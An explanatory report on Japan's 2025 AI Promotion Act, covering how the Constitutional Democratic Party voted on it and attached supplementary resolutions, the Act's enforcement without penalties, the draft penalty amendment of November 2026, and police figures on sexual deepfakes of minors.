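# Japan's Constitutional Democratic Party and the 2025 AI Promotion Act

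## The Act, the party and how the Diet handled the bill

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first law dedicated to artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, enacted it on 28 May 2025. As its longer official title indicates, the Act is mostly meant to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology in Japan. A smaller part deals with the harm that AI can do, and the Act has no penalties.

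The Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan (CDP, or Rikken Minshuto), the centre-left party that led the opposition in both houses at the time, thought the bill did too little to address AI risks. It still voted for the bill, with its concerns attached in non-binding supplementary resolutions addressed to the government.

### What is in the Act

The official bilingual text, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve people's lives and the economy by promoting AI research, development and use in a comprehensive and planned way. The basic principles in Article 3 are largely about capability. Japan is to keep the ability to do its own AI research, make its AI industry more competitive and treat the technology as important for national security. Only the fourth paragraph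 addresses harm. It requires the state to ensure transparency and take other necessary measures because improper development or use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The Act does not list forbidden uses or rank AI systems by risk.

The Act centres on a new body, the AI Strategy Headquarters. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Headquarters drafts a Basic AI Plan, which the Prime Minister puts to the Cabinet for approval (Article 18). Since the Headquarters consists of the Cabinet's members, the same people draft and approve the plan, without a vote in the Diet.

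Articles 4 to 8 assign responsibilities to different groups. Universities, research institutes and citizens are to "endeavor" to cooperate with government measures. Article 7 uses stronger wording for "AI-using businesses" (*katsuyo jigyosha*), meaning anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or otherwise uses AI in business. They are to try to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local measures, which is the closest the Act comes to an obligation on industry.

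Two articles give the government its tools for dealing with risk. Article 13 requires it to draw up guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, in keeping with international norms. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and considers countermeasures. Based on the results, it gives guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". Article 16 does not let the government order a company to hand over documents or withdraw a service.

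Article 2 of the supplementary provisions also requires the government to review how the Act is working, but sets no date for the review. The government must consider international trends and social and economic change, and act on the results if it finds that necessary.

White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* classes the Act as a "fundamental law", the Japanese term for legislation that sets basic policy and leaves the detail for later. It cites Article 10, under which the state is to take the legislative and financial measures that its AI policy requires. Stricter rules could therefore follow in separate laws if later governments and Diets choose to make them.

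### The government's case for a law

The bill grew out of a study group that the Cabinet Office formed in July 2024 to plan the next steps in AI regulation. According to White & Case, the group's interim summary of 4 February 2025 contained most of what went into the Act. The Cabinet Office then made its public case for the bill in a one-slide outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, which starts by claiming that Japan is behind in developing and using AI and that many of its people are uneasy about it.

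The officials cited Stanford University's AI Index for the first claim. Private investment in AI in 2023 came to about $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in Britain. Japan ranked twelfth, with about $0.7 billion. The rest of the evidence came from surveys. The first two rows below are from a government white paper on communications, and the last two are from a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG.

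| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| Think current rules and laws make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| Think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The Cabinet Office concluded from this that Japan needed a new law, in addition to its criminal code and industry-specific laws, to promote innovation while responding to risks. The stated ambition was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

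The investment and usage figures fit that conclusion, but the survey on public unease fits it less well. KPMG's figure doesn't show what kind of regulation people wanted, and some of the 77% may have been content with guidelines. Still, Japan had the highest demand for regulation of the four countries and the lowest confidence in existing rules, and the government responded with a law that relies mainly on advice to deal with misuse. In its own account of the bill, the CDP later accepted both of the government's premises but disagreed with the remedy.

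By November 2025 the Cabinet Office had newer figures, which appear in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (内閣府, 2025), a briefing on its expert panel's work. They cover 2024, so they predate the Act. The share of individuals in Japan who had used generative AI had almost tripled to 26.7%, and 55.2% of companies used it at work. Usage had also risen in the other countries, reaching 68.8% of individuals in the United States and 81.2% in China. Japan's private investment had risen to about $0.9 billion, but its rank had slipped to fourteenth. The officials considered "not using AI" the greatest risk.

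### The CDP in 2025, and what became of it

In the general election of October 2024, the CDP gained 50 seats, bringing its total to 148 of the 465 in the House of Representatives, the lower house. The coalition of Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the smaller Komeito lost its majority there. According to the CDP's annual Diet report, 立憲民主党 (2025), the government could no longer get budgets or important bills through the lower house without opposition help. The CDP, led by former prime minister Yoshihiko Noda, used this leverage to seek amendments to government bills. By its own count, it proposed 24 in the ordinary session of January to June 2025, and ten passed.

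This gave the CDP some bargaining power, but far less than a veto. The government needed some opposition votes, but these could come from other parties. In the same session, the CDP opposed a bill to reorganise the Science Council of Japan, the national academy, and proposed its own amendment. The Diet rejected the amendment and passed the bill. The coalition also kept its majority in the House of Councillors, the upper house, until the July 2025 election, and the AI bill had become law by then.

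The CDP has changed since those votes. On 15 January 2026 Noda and Komeito's leader, Tetsuo Saito, agreed to found a new centrist party, as Komeito (2026) announced the next day. Komeito had already left its long alliance with the LDP. The new party, the Centrist Reform Alliance (CRA), started with 165 lower-house members, 144 of them from the CDP, according to The Nation's *New Centrist Party launched with 165 lawmakers* (2026). The CDP remained a separate party, now mainly in the upper house.

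The alliance won just 49 seats in the lower-house election of February 2026, and only 21 of those members had a CDP background. Jiji Press' *Opposition CDP Tells CRA, Komeito of Decision against Merger* (2026) reports that in August the CDP, then led by Shunichi Mizuoka, declined to merge with the CRA and Komeito. The CRA broke up on 16 September. Xinhua's *Japan's opposition alliance splits, new party to be launched* (2026) reports that all but one of its lower-house members left, with the Komeito members returning to their old party and the CRA's leader, Junya Ogawa, planning a new one for the former CDP members. The new party is called Minshu Kaikaku no Kai, roughly "Democratic Reform Association". The former CDP leader Kenta Izumi chose not to join it, according to TBS NEWS DIG's *【独自】元中道・泉健太衆院議員、新党「民主改革の会」に入党しない意向* (2026).

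The spring 2025 votes on AI were the CDP's in both houses. Lower-house positions between the February election and September 2026 are mostly the CRA's. Policy statements from most of 2026 may be joint work, because the CDP, the CRA and Komeito agreed in February to integrate their policy committees (Komeito, 2026). The CDP went back to running its policy council alone on 15 October, according to *立憲、政調審議会を単独開催に 中道・公明との3党合同から転換、徳永政調会長「他の野党とも協力」* (春夏冬, 2026).

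### How a bill becomes law, and two ways to leave a mark on it

Most of the detailed work on a Japanese bill happens in committee. The Cabinet submits the bill to one house, usually the lower, and that house refers it to a standing committee, whose members question ministers and officials. The committee votes, then the full house votes in plenary session. The other house repeats both steps. Normally the bill becomes law once both houses have passed the same text. In each house, the AI bill went to the Cabinet Committee, which handles matters under the Cabinet Office.

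The Science Council bill, which went through the same lower-house committee that spring, shows the usual pace of deliberation. The council's president, Mamoru Mitsuishi, described the bill's progress in a notice to members, *日本学術会議法案の国会審議について（報告及び今後の対応）* (光石, 2025). Deliberation in the lower house began on 18 April. The committee examined the bill on 25 April, 7 May and 9 May, and on 9 May it approved the bill unchanged and adopted a supplementary resolution. The plenary passed the bill on 13 May, and it moved to the upper house.

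In the same session, the CDP sought amendments to a government bill revising the whistleblower protection law. The bill called for a review of the new rules about five years after they took effect. The CDP did not get everything it wanted, but according to the party's Diet report, it did get the period cut to three years. Because the amendment is part of the law, it binds future governments unless the Diet changes it. The AI Promotion Act's review clause does not specify a number of years.

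A supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*) is a statement of how the government should apply a new law, which the committee adopts alongside the bill. The lower-house resolution on the AI bill, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), opens with the usual formula that the government "should" bear the following points in mind and leave nothing undone in applying the law. The upper-house resolution, 参議院's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*, has a similar opening, in which the government "should" take appropriate measures. Such resolutions are not legally binding, but they give the opposition a written standard that it can later cite to ministers. They are also much easier to get than amendments, because they leave the government's bill unchanged.

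In 2025 the CDP relied on resolutions for the AI bill, while it obtained amendments to other bills, including one on cyber defence.

The Diet passed the AI bill three months after it was submitted. Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the submission to 28 February, and The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) reports the final vote.

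| Date (2025) | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The Cabinet submits the bill to the House of Representatives |
| 24 April | The lower-house Cabinet Committee adopts its supplementary resolution |
| 16 May | The bill is before the upper-house plenary, so the lower house has finished with it |
| 28 May | The House of Councillors passes the bill by majority vote, and it becomes law |
| 4 June | Promulgation; the principles, duties and basic measures take effect |
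| 1 September | The chapters on the Basic AI Plan and the Headquarters take effect, and with them the whole Act |

Because the Act took effect in two stages, the duty to cooperate (Article 7) and the provision for guidance and advice (Article 16) came into force three months before the Headquarters existed. The Headquarters first met on 12 September, according to White & Case. It published the Article 13 guidelines on 19 December, and the Cabinet approved the first Basic AI Plan four days later. The government's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 followed the Act's order of priorities. Of the 502.7 billion yen, 455.9 billion was for strengthening Japan's capacity to develop AI and 1.1 billion was for AI governance.

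## The vote in favour and the supplementary resolutions

The CDP explained its vote on the AI bill in its 2025 Diet report (p. 4). The party gave two examples of how the bill fell short on AI risks. The bill did not include a principle that AI development and use should be human-centred, and it did not spell out measures against deepfake pornography (sexual images or video of a real person made or altered with AI), including child pornography. The party attached a supplementary resolution on these and other points and voted for the bill.

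Both complaints are about wording missing from the bill. The passage does not mention the lack of penalties, although both committees took up the problem of businesses that ignore the government's guidance. The CDP published this account after the July 2025 upper-house election, in a volume on its Diet achievements, and did not explain why an inadequate bill deserved its support.

### How the parties voted

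The bill passed two committee votes and two plenary votes, and no large party opposed it. Its supporters included the governing LDP and Komeito, as well as the opposition CDP, Nippon Ishin no Kai (the Japan Innovation Party) and Democratic Party for the People (DPP). The Japanese Communist Party (JCP) and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing populist party, voted against it in both houses.

The positions below come from the CDP's Diet report, The Japan News and two 2025 articles in the newsletter Japan Press Weekly, *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* and *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI*.

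| Date (2025) | Vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Lower-house Cabinet Committee | LDP, Komeito, CDP, Ishin | JCP, Reiwa |
| 24 April | Lower-house plenary | CDP and the other parties | JCP, Reiwa |
| 27 May | Upper-house Cabinet Committee | A majority of the committee | JCP |
| 28 May | Upper-house plenary | LDP, Komeito, CDP, Ishin, DPP | JCP, Reiwa, the NHK Party, members outside any group |

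The government's copy of the lower-house resolution is dated 24 April, six days after the committee voted on the bill. The CDP's list of bills, which uses plenary dates throughout, gives 24 April as the date of the plenary vote. The Cabinet Committee almost certainly adopted the resolution together with the bill on 18 April, and the government's copy carries the plenary date by mistake. The upper-house resolution has the expected date of 27 May, the day before the final vote.

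The JCP opposed the bill because it did not ban the military use of AI. In the lower-house committee, the JCP's Tetsuya Shiokawa pointed to the bill's basic principle that treats AI as important for national security. He linked this to a December 2023 agreement between Japan and the United States on joint AI research for unmanned aircraft to fly alongside next-generation fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had since presented a concept for such aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. A Defence Ministry official replied that the ministry had not yet decided what the aircraft would be able to do. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa wanted a broader promise not to use AI for any military purpose.

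Satoshi Inoue made the JCP's case in the upper-house committee. He noted that the government had budgeted that year, for the first time, for Ground Self-Defence Force attack drones, and asked whether the ministry would let the force become more lethal. The official answering him said that greater lethality was one factor in reducing Japan's own casualties. Japan Press Weekly, which covers the JCP sympathetically, records Reiwa's vote against the bill but not its reasons.

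The CDP wanted more protection for individuals, which the government could provide later through guidelines or other laws. The JCP, however, objected to one of the bill's purposes, so a resolution on how to apply the law could hardly satisfy it. Neither committee mentioned weapons or military use in its resolution.

### The amendment that failed

The CDP tried to amend the AI bill, but not on the points it later emphasised. On 18 April, the day of the committee vote, the CDP and Yushi no Kai, a small lower-house group, filed an amendment to change the "duty" (*sekimu*) of citizens to their "effort" (*doryoku*). The committee rejected it. The change would have been mostly symbolic, because the duty in Article 8 is only to "endeavor" to cooperate. The Cabinet Office's summary of the enacted law still lists citizens among those with duties.

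The party's only amendment to the bill concerned a word about citizens, and the party left human-centred AI and deepfakes to a non-binding text. The Diet report mentions the amendment only in a table at the back, not in the passage on page 4.

The same table suggests why the CDP did not get more. Ten of the party's amendments passed that session, 11 failed and three were withdrawn. The LDP co-sponsored none of the 11 that failed and nine of the ten that passed; the CDP filed the other one, an amendment to a bill on ageing apartment buildings, alone. Although the government had lost its lower-house majority, in practice the CDP nearly always needed the LDP's agreement to change a bill, and it did not have that agreement for its AI amendment.

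The cyber defence bill allowed the government to obtain communications data, and critics feared that this would infringe the constitutionally protected secrecy of communications. The CDP drafted amendments, filed them on 4 April jointly with the LDP, Komeito, Ishin, the DPP and Yushi no Kai, and then voted for the amended bill. The amended law states that the government must not unduly restrict the secrecy of communications, requires an independent body to report to the Diet on matters such as how much data the government has obtained, and provides for a review after three years.

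The constitutional issue probably gave the party more bargaining power there. The AI bill gave the government few powers that needed restraining, and the CDP complained that the bill did too little. The Diet report does not record whether the party asked the LDP for a clause on deepfakes or human-centred AI.

The CDP often handled bills this way. On a disaster relief bill that spring, it joined other opposition parties in proposing an amendment to strengthen welfare services for people affected by disasters. When the amendment failed, the party attached a resolution and voted for the government's bill. It also voted for bills on radio spectrum auctions, childcare and the national ID number system while attaching resolutions to them.

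### What the two committees asked for

The lower-house resolution has 15 points and the upper-house resolution has 20. Each includes both of the CDP's complaints. In the first point, the committees asked the government to make respect for human dignity a precondition of AI research and use, in line with the existing "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI". They also asked for research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI operate according to human ethics, values and purposes. A later point in each resolution is about deepfake pornography, the only request The Japan Times singled out when it reported the bill's enactment.

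Much of the rest aims to help Japan's AI industry. In the second point, the committees reminded the government to consider the benefits of adopting AI, as well as ways to minimise risk, when drawing up the Basic AI Plan and the guidelines. They noted that most generative AI services used in Japan were foreign and that their Japanese output had problems. They wanted government and industry to work together on domestic services built on Japanese-language models. They also asked for lower barriers to startups, more investment and training, and wider use of AI in public services.

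Several points in the resolutions are meant to limit the burden on businesses. One calls on the government to avoid duplicate reporting for companies that already report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Another, in the lower house resolution, tells officials to protect trade secrets and not to ask businesses for too much information, but it also asks the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignore guidance.

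The upper-house committee kept all 15 points in some form. Two of its five extra points come from splitting longer ones, and three are on new subjects:

- **Jobs:** The government should study AI's effects on employment and support retraining.
- **Data centres:** It should plan their construction around the electricity supply and reduce their environmental impact. It should also consider how they can coexist with local communities, for instance by having operators inform residents about lost sunlight and waste heat.
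- **Discrimination and false information:** It should promote technology that reduces these risks and encourage businesses to be transparent and prevent inappropriate output.

The committee also expanded some of the existing points, adding, for example, that public bodies should not use efficiency gains from AI as an easy reason to cut staff and that the government should support Japanese AI companies' expansion abroad.

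It is unclear who wrote the resolution. Neither text names the member who moved it or the parties behind it, and the CDP's statement that it attached a resolution does not make the party the sole author. Such resolutions can have sponsors from both government and opposition parties. 参議院 (2025), an extract from the minutes of an upper-house special committee, records that in December 2024 the CDP's Makiko Kishi moved a resolution on a digital government bill on behalf of the LDP, Komeito, Ishin, the DPP and her own parliamentary group. That resolution also combined a warning about risk, namely reliance on foreign cloud providers, with a call to support domestic companies.

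If the AI resolutions came about in the same way, other parties may have asked for the pro-industry points in return for their support. The CDP may also have wanted some of those points itself, since it agreed that Japan was behind. The points on human-centred AI and deepfakes closely match the party's stated complaints, which suggests that it contributed to at least those.

### The reasoning behind the yes vote

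The CDP considered the bill inadequate, but voting for it made sense if the party believed that some law was better than none, that later governments or Diets could fill the gaps, and that a resolution would get the government to act. The party did not set out its reasoning this way, but there is some evidence on each belief.

A weak law is better than none as long as it does no harm. The AI bill left existing laws in place and required the government to write guidelines and analyse cases of harm. On the CDP's view of the risks, that was a small gain. The JCP thought the bill would do harm by opening the way to AI weapons, so it had good reason to prefer no law. Even on the CDP's view, ministers might treat a weak law as a reason not to write a stronger one.

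The CDP could not have stopped the bill. If it had joined the JCP and Reiwa in voting no, the bill's other supporters would still have had a majority in both houses.

The AI bill could have received a resolution even if the CDP had voted against it. Of the session's first 48 government bills, 47 came to a vote in the lower house, according to the Diet report's list, and committees attached resolutions to 43 of them. The CDP opposed four of those 43, including the Science Council bill. Supporting the AI bill may still have helped the party get its own points into the resolution, because other parties have little reason to accommodate a party that plans to vote no. But resolutions are a routine part of passing bills in Japan, so getting one was not much of a concession from the government.

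Filling the gaps later depends on someone returning to the law, and the Act's review clause has no deadline. In the same session, the CDP obtained three-year reviews in the cyber defence law, a law on payment services and the whistleblower law. For the AI bill, it settled for a request in the resolutions for constant review of the Act, the Basic AI Plan and the guidelines, which left the timing to the government. After the February 2026 election, the party's former lower-house members were also far too few to force a review.

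The weakest of the three beliefs was that a resolution would get the government to act. Four points in the lower-house text could lead to tougher rules on deepfake pornography, businesses that ignore guidance, new risks that existing law cannot handle, and intellectual property. All four end with nearly the same request, that the government consider the matter and take "necessary measures" based on the results. Officials can comply by studying the question and deciding that no measures are necessary.

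The government has acted on some of the easier requests. Both committees wanted an expert panel to advise the AI Strategy Headquarters at an early date, and by November 2025 the Cabinet Office was reporting on the work of one. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本のAI法制* (2026), the second Basic AI Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, commits the government to "proactive and constant review" of the AI system, including the Act. The committees had used the same Japanese phrase for constant review (*fudan no minaoshi*), but it is a stock phrase in Japanese policy documents and the Act already called for a review, so the government might well have made the commitment without the committees' request. As of August 2026, the Act still had no penalties.

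## Enforcement without penalties

The Act requires businesses to cooperate with the government and lets the government investigate harm and give advice. It has no sanction for a business that refuses.

According to One Asia Lawyers Group, Article 7's duty to cooperate is effectively the only provision addressed to companies. It applies even to a company whose staff merely use a chatbot at work, and it is vague because what a company must do depends on the measures the government adopts.

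Article 16 gives the government the power to investigate and advise. The government "is to" give guidance and advice based on its findings, wording that One Asia Lawyers Group considers stronger than "may" and a sign that officials could use the power actively. The Cabinet Office had described a more modest purpose when drafting the bill. In January 2025 notes for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, it wrote that the article was meant to improve understanding of AI and so encourage its proper use. Much of the information gathering was to consist of surveys.

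If a business fails to cooperate, the government can respond with guidance under Article 16, which the business can also ignore. Adding a fine to Article 7 would not work well, because almost any company in Japan could be liable and "cooperate" does not describe specific conduct that a court could punish. A workable penalty needs a narrower duty, such as answering a specific request or obeying an order.

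### Can the government name a company?

One Asia Lawyers Group cites press reports that the government was considering publishing the names of businesses in some cases. The Act does not mention this. The nearest basis is Article 16, which allows the government to provide information to businesses "and other people" and to take "other necessary measures". The drafters listed alerts about cases that might infringe people's rights, new policies to promote AI and reviews of existing rules as examples of such measures, but did not list naming companies.

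The government can probably name a service when it warns the public, because an alert about a dangerous app is of little use if people can't tell which app it is. Naming a company to punish it for ignoring advice is harder to justify from the Act's text, which does not set out when the government may do so or give the company a chance to respond first. The threat of being named would also be weaker against an obscure operator abroad, which may not care, than against a listed Japanese company with a reputation to protect.

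### A foreign operator that ignores guidance

Suppose a company with no office in Japan offers a Japanese-language app that clones voices. Fraudsters use it to imitate their victims' relatives on the phone, and the company does not check whether users have permission to copy a voice. The drafters gave synthetic voices used for fraud as an example of wrongful use.

Although the Act has no explicit clause on businesses abroad, it probably applies to this company. In the lower-house plenary session on 8 April 2025, the minister in charge of the bill said it would cover foreign operators doing business with people or companies in Japan, for instance by offering AI in Japanese. The government's December 2025 guidelines also count overseas operators as AI-using businesses. The company would therefore have a duty to cooperate.

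Article 16 lets officials investigate the case because the app's misuse has harmed people in Japan. They can talk to victims, study the app and ask the company about its safeguards. According to Japanese Law Translation's text, Article 25 also lets the AI Strategy Headquarters ask private parties for cooperation when "particularly necessary". The drafters mainly had hearings with outside experts in mind, however. If the company does not reply, it breaches its duty but faces no penalty. The Act gives officials no power to demand its records or inspect its offices.

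If they learn enough anyway, they can advise the company to verify consent or to mark its recordings as AI-generated. They could cite the published guidelines, which ask businesses to assess the risk of criminal misuse and to develop ways of identifying AI output, such as watermarks, but which are not binding either.

Once the company has ignored this advice, the government can repeat it and warn the public. Because Article 16 also covers advice to "other people", officials could ask app stores to remove the app, or ask phone companies to alert their customers, and some might agree. Officials could also seek help from the company's home government. The Act does not allow them to order changes to the app, block it in Japan or fine the company.

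Other laws may help, since police can pursue the fraudsters and victims can try to sue the company that made the tool. In April 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published a guide to how existing civil liability rules apply when AI causes harm. But a fraudster's crime does not automatically make the company liable, and a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Japan. If these routes fail, the government would need a new law.

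### The argument over penalties in 2025

The government chose this design deliberately. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill indicated that existing laws would continue to deal with much of the harm. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the government's expert group had found that those laws already covered many important risks, including those to confidential information, copyright and privacy.

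Officials also worried about holding back a country that was already behind. In the drafting notes, they argued that public anxiety was one reason for Japan's low use of AI. They cited a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried, while about 70% of those who had not were more worried than hopeful. In another survey that year, more than half of those who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, gave concerns such as accuracy, safety and privacy as a reason.

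The drafters concluded that Japan had to ease people's fears if it wanted them to use AI more. This is a reason to control risks, but it does not favour voluntary rules over binding ones. If people avoid AI because they don't trust it, enforceable rules might increase its use. The polls don't establish that distrust keeps people from using AI, because non-users may be worried mainly because they lack experience with it.

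The notes also defended non-binding guidelines on the grounds that existing international norms did not necessarily require countries to impose binding rules. That shows only that Japan was free to choose this approach. The government could cite the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process as evidence that companies cooperate voluntarily. Nineteen organisations, including seven Japanese companies, published reports in its first round in April 2025, and 24 had submitted them by December. But these organisations volunteered for scrutiny, so their participation is weak evidence of how an operator that ignores the government would behave.

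The Yomiuri Shimbun, a major Japanese newspaper, called the planned regulation insufficient in a March 2025 editorial, published in English as The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025). It asked, "Without any enforceable measures, will development companies follow the government's guidance?" and urged the parties to consider revising the bill. Some members of the governing LDP had wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, but the government had decided against them.

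It gave two examples of misuse. Fraudsters had flooded social media with AI-generated videos of famous people promoting fake investments. In a public consultation on energy policy, about 4,000 of the 40,000 submissions were thought to be AI-written messages sent in bulk by opponents of nuclear power.

Both examples show real harm, but users of AI caused it, and the editorial called for enforceable measures against developers. Penalties on developers would help only if a developer could reasonably have prevented the misuse. Such prevention is easier to imagine for celebrity videos than for ordinary political messages, which any chatbot can write.

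The CDP did not call for penalties in its one proposed amendment or in the account of the bill in its Diet report. It is unclear whether the party has since proposed penalties or any other revision of the Act. The best-documented pressure for penalties came from within the LDP.

### What the resolutions asked for on enforcement

The committees asked the government to consider stronger measures but did not specifically ask for penalties. Point 9 of the lower-house resolution asks officials not to burden businesses too heavily. It also asks the government to study "effective measures" against those that ignore guidance, but only for matters that could pose a serious risk.

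These requests are compatible if the government keeps the burden light for most companies and reserves strong measures for a few dangerous cases. They are harder to reconcile during an investigation, because officials often can't tell whether a risk is serious until they have seen information that the company would rather keep secret.

The upper-house committee separated the two requests and broadened the one on enforcement. Point 13 contains the protections for businesses. In point 14, the committee asks the government to collect information quickly from businesses and users when AI has harmed people's rights, and to set up a system for detecting accidents early. It also asks for effective measures to deal with overseas operators and with businesses that ignore guidance, and for closer international cooperation.

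The upper-house text does not require the risk to be serious. It also explicitly mentions overseas operators, which the lower-house text does not. The voice-cloning company would clearly fall under point 14. Under the lower-house text, the government would first have to decide whether phone fraud was a serious enough risk.

In a separate request (point 14 in the lower house and point 19 in the upper house), the committees asked the government to consider risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, if a new risk emerges that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle. This is a strict condition because the risk must be new and must already have emerged. A familiar harm that the government handles badly might not qualify.

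The drafters had similarly described the Act's review clause as a way to respond, with legislation if necessary, to risks that had not yet appeared in early 2025. They were willing to act once a new risk was expected, whereas the committees referred to risks that had already emerged.

### Voluntary guidelines and a call for penalties

The government began with voluntary measures. Its guidelines of 19 December 2025 do not set a fixed standard of proper AI use. Each organisation is to decide what is appropriate given the purpose of its AI and its own role in society. For businesses and research bodies, they recommend five kinds of action:

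- involving senior management in overseeing AI throughout its life cycle
- explaining, within reason, where training data came from and what the AI's limits are
- assessing safety risks, including criminal misuse
- planning for how to restore services after a failure
- talking to the owners of data, and for influential AI providers, looking at ways to share profits with them

The guidelines also recommend a risk-based approach, but here the term refers to how an organisation manages its own AI. The two committees had used it for regulation by the state.

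UPI's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the LDP's panel on AI and Web3 drew up recommendations asking the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore requests for reports or information. The panel argued that without penalties the government had little power over uncooperative operators. Its concerns included deepfakes and foreign AI services that produced images resembling Japanese anime and manga characters without permission. It wanted operators to explain their safeguards, how they handled training data and any corrective steps they had taken.

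In the voice-cloning example, this proposal would have filled the gap at the investigation stage. A company could still have rejected the government's advice, but it would have risked a penalty for refusing to answer questions. The proposal was close to what the lower-house committee had asked for a year earlier, except that the LDP panel was willing to mention penalties.

The second Basic AI Plan, of July 2026, did not introduce penalties. It promised constant review and committed the government to using its Article 16 investigations more flexibly and to gathering expertise in the AI Strategy Headquarters so that officials would check rules and guidelines more often. The government planned to keep studying who should be responsible when AI causes harm, and to revise the plan every year for the time being. One Asia Lawyers Group concluded in August that the Act was partly a foothold for stricter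 regulation later.

### The draft amendment of November 2026

The government moved towards penalties that autumn. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of changes to the Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the draft, businesses with AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures, and the government could require reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties.

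A second version followed on 18 November. As 日本時事新聞 reported, it applied to providers, including overseas operators, of high-performance AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Companies could be penalized only for failing to make required reports or obey orders, so an unsafe model would not by itself lead to a fine.

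On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives the proposed penalties and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the companies the rules would cover. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, adds that companies would have to report serious incidents.

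| | The Act as of early December 2026 | The draft amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Additional duties for businesses with high-performance AI, including foreign ones |
| Main duty | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures and report serious incidents |
| Investigation | Officials ask for information | Required reports and on-site inspections |
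| If the company refuses | More guidance and advice | Recommendations and binding orders |
| Maximum penalty | None | 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses, one year in prison for individuals |

The fine is small for a leading AI company. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its transparency rules. In Japan, the inspections, orders and risk of prison would probably matter more than the fine, at least for companies with staff in the country. Inspecting a developer's offices in the United States would be much harder. In mid-November the government had still not decided which businesses to regulate, or how to protect Japanese users if the rules covered American developers, according to IT之家's earlier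 report based on Kyodo.

The draft is close to the risk-based regulation that both committees had asked the government to consider. Its stated targets are AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control over advanced AI, which suggests that these newer threats did more than the resolutions to prompt it. It does less about the everyday harm to individuals covered by the upper house's point 14. A developer of a powerful model could be fined for defying a government order. The new rules would probably not cover the voice-cloning company, because its app could not help anyone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Unless the final bill is broader, the government could still only give the company guidance and advice.

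## Deepfakes and other harm to individuals

The CDP was right that the bill had no specific measures against deepfake pornography. A specific clause could have obliged the government to deal with the problem, whereas Article 16 lets officials decide which harms to study.

Before the AI Strategy Headquarters existed, officials used Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act for two studies, one on AI that makes sexual deepfakes and one on AI in hiring and staff appraisal. The Headquarters received the Cabinet Office's summary of both at its first meeting in September 2025.

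The officials checked about 50 web apps that reportedly made sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies had suspended the others, or told their operators to shut down the function, for breaking the cloud companies' terms of use. The remaining apps easily produced realistic images and videos. At least 10,000 image and video generators were also available to download, and some could make sexual deepfakes. Cloud companies can't switch off these programs once they are on someone's computer. The programs take more skill to install than web apps, but guides were circulating, and the officials concluded that junior high and high school pupils could easily use the programs.

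A non-profit that supports victims told the officials that the targets had shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. The cases it knew of had increased in March and April, presumably because people were misusing graduation albums. Most of the images circulated in closed online communities, so the officials thought they were probably seeing only part of the problem.

### What the police have recorded

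The National Police Agency first released figures on deepfake victims under 18 in December 2025. Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* reports 79 cases from January to September of that year. In its full-year report, the agency counted 114 cases, up from 110 in 2024. The number then rose sharply, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026).

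| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 114 | 123 |
| Suspect from the victim's school | 65 | 83 |
| Victim in junior high school | 66 | 79 |
| Victim in high school | 32 | 38 |
| Victim in elementary school | 6 | 3 |

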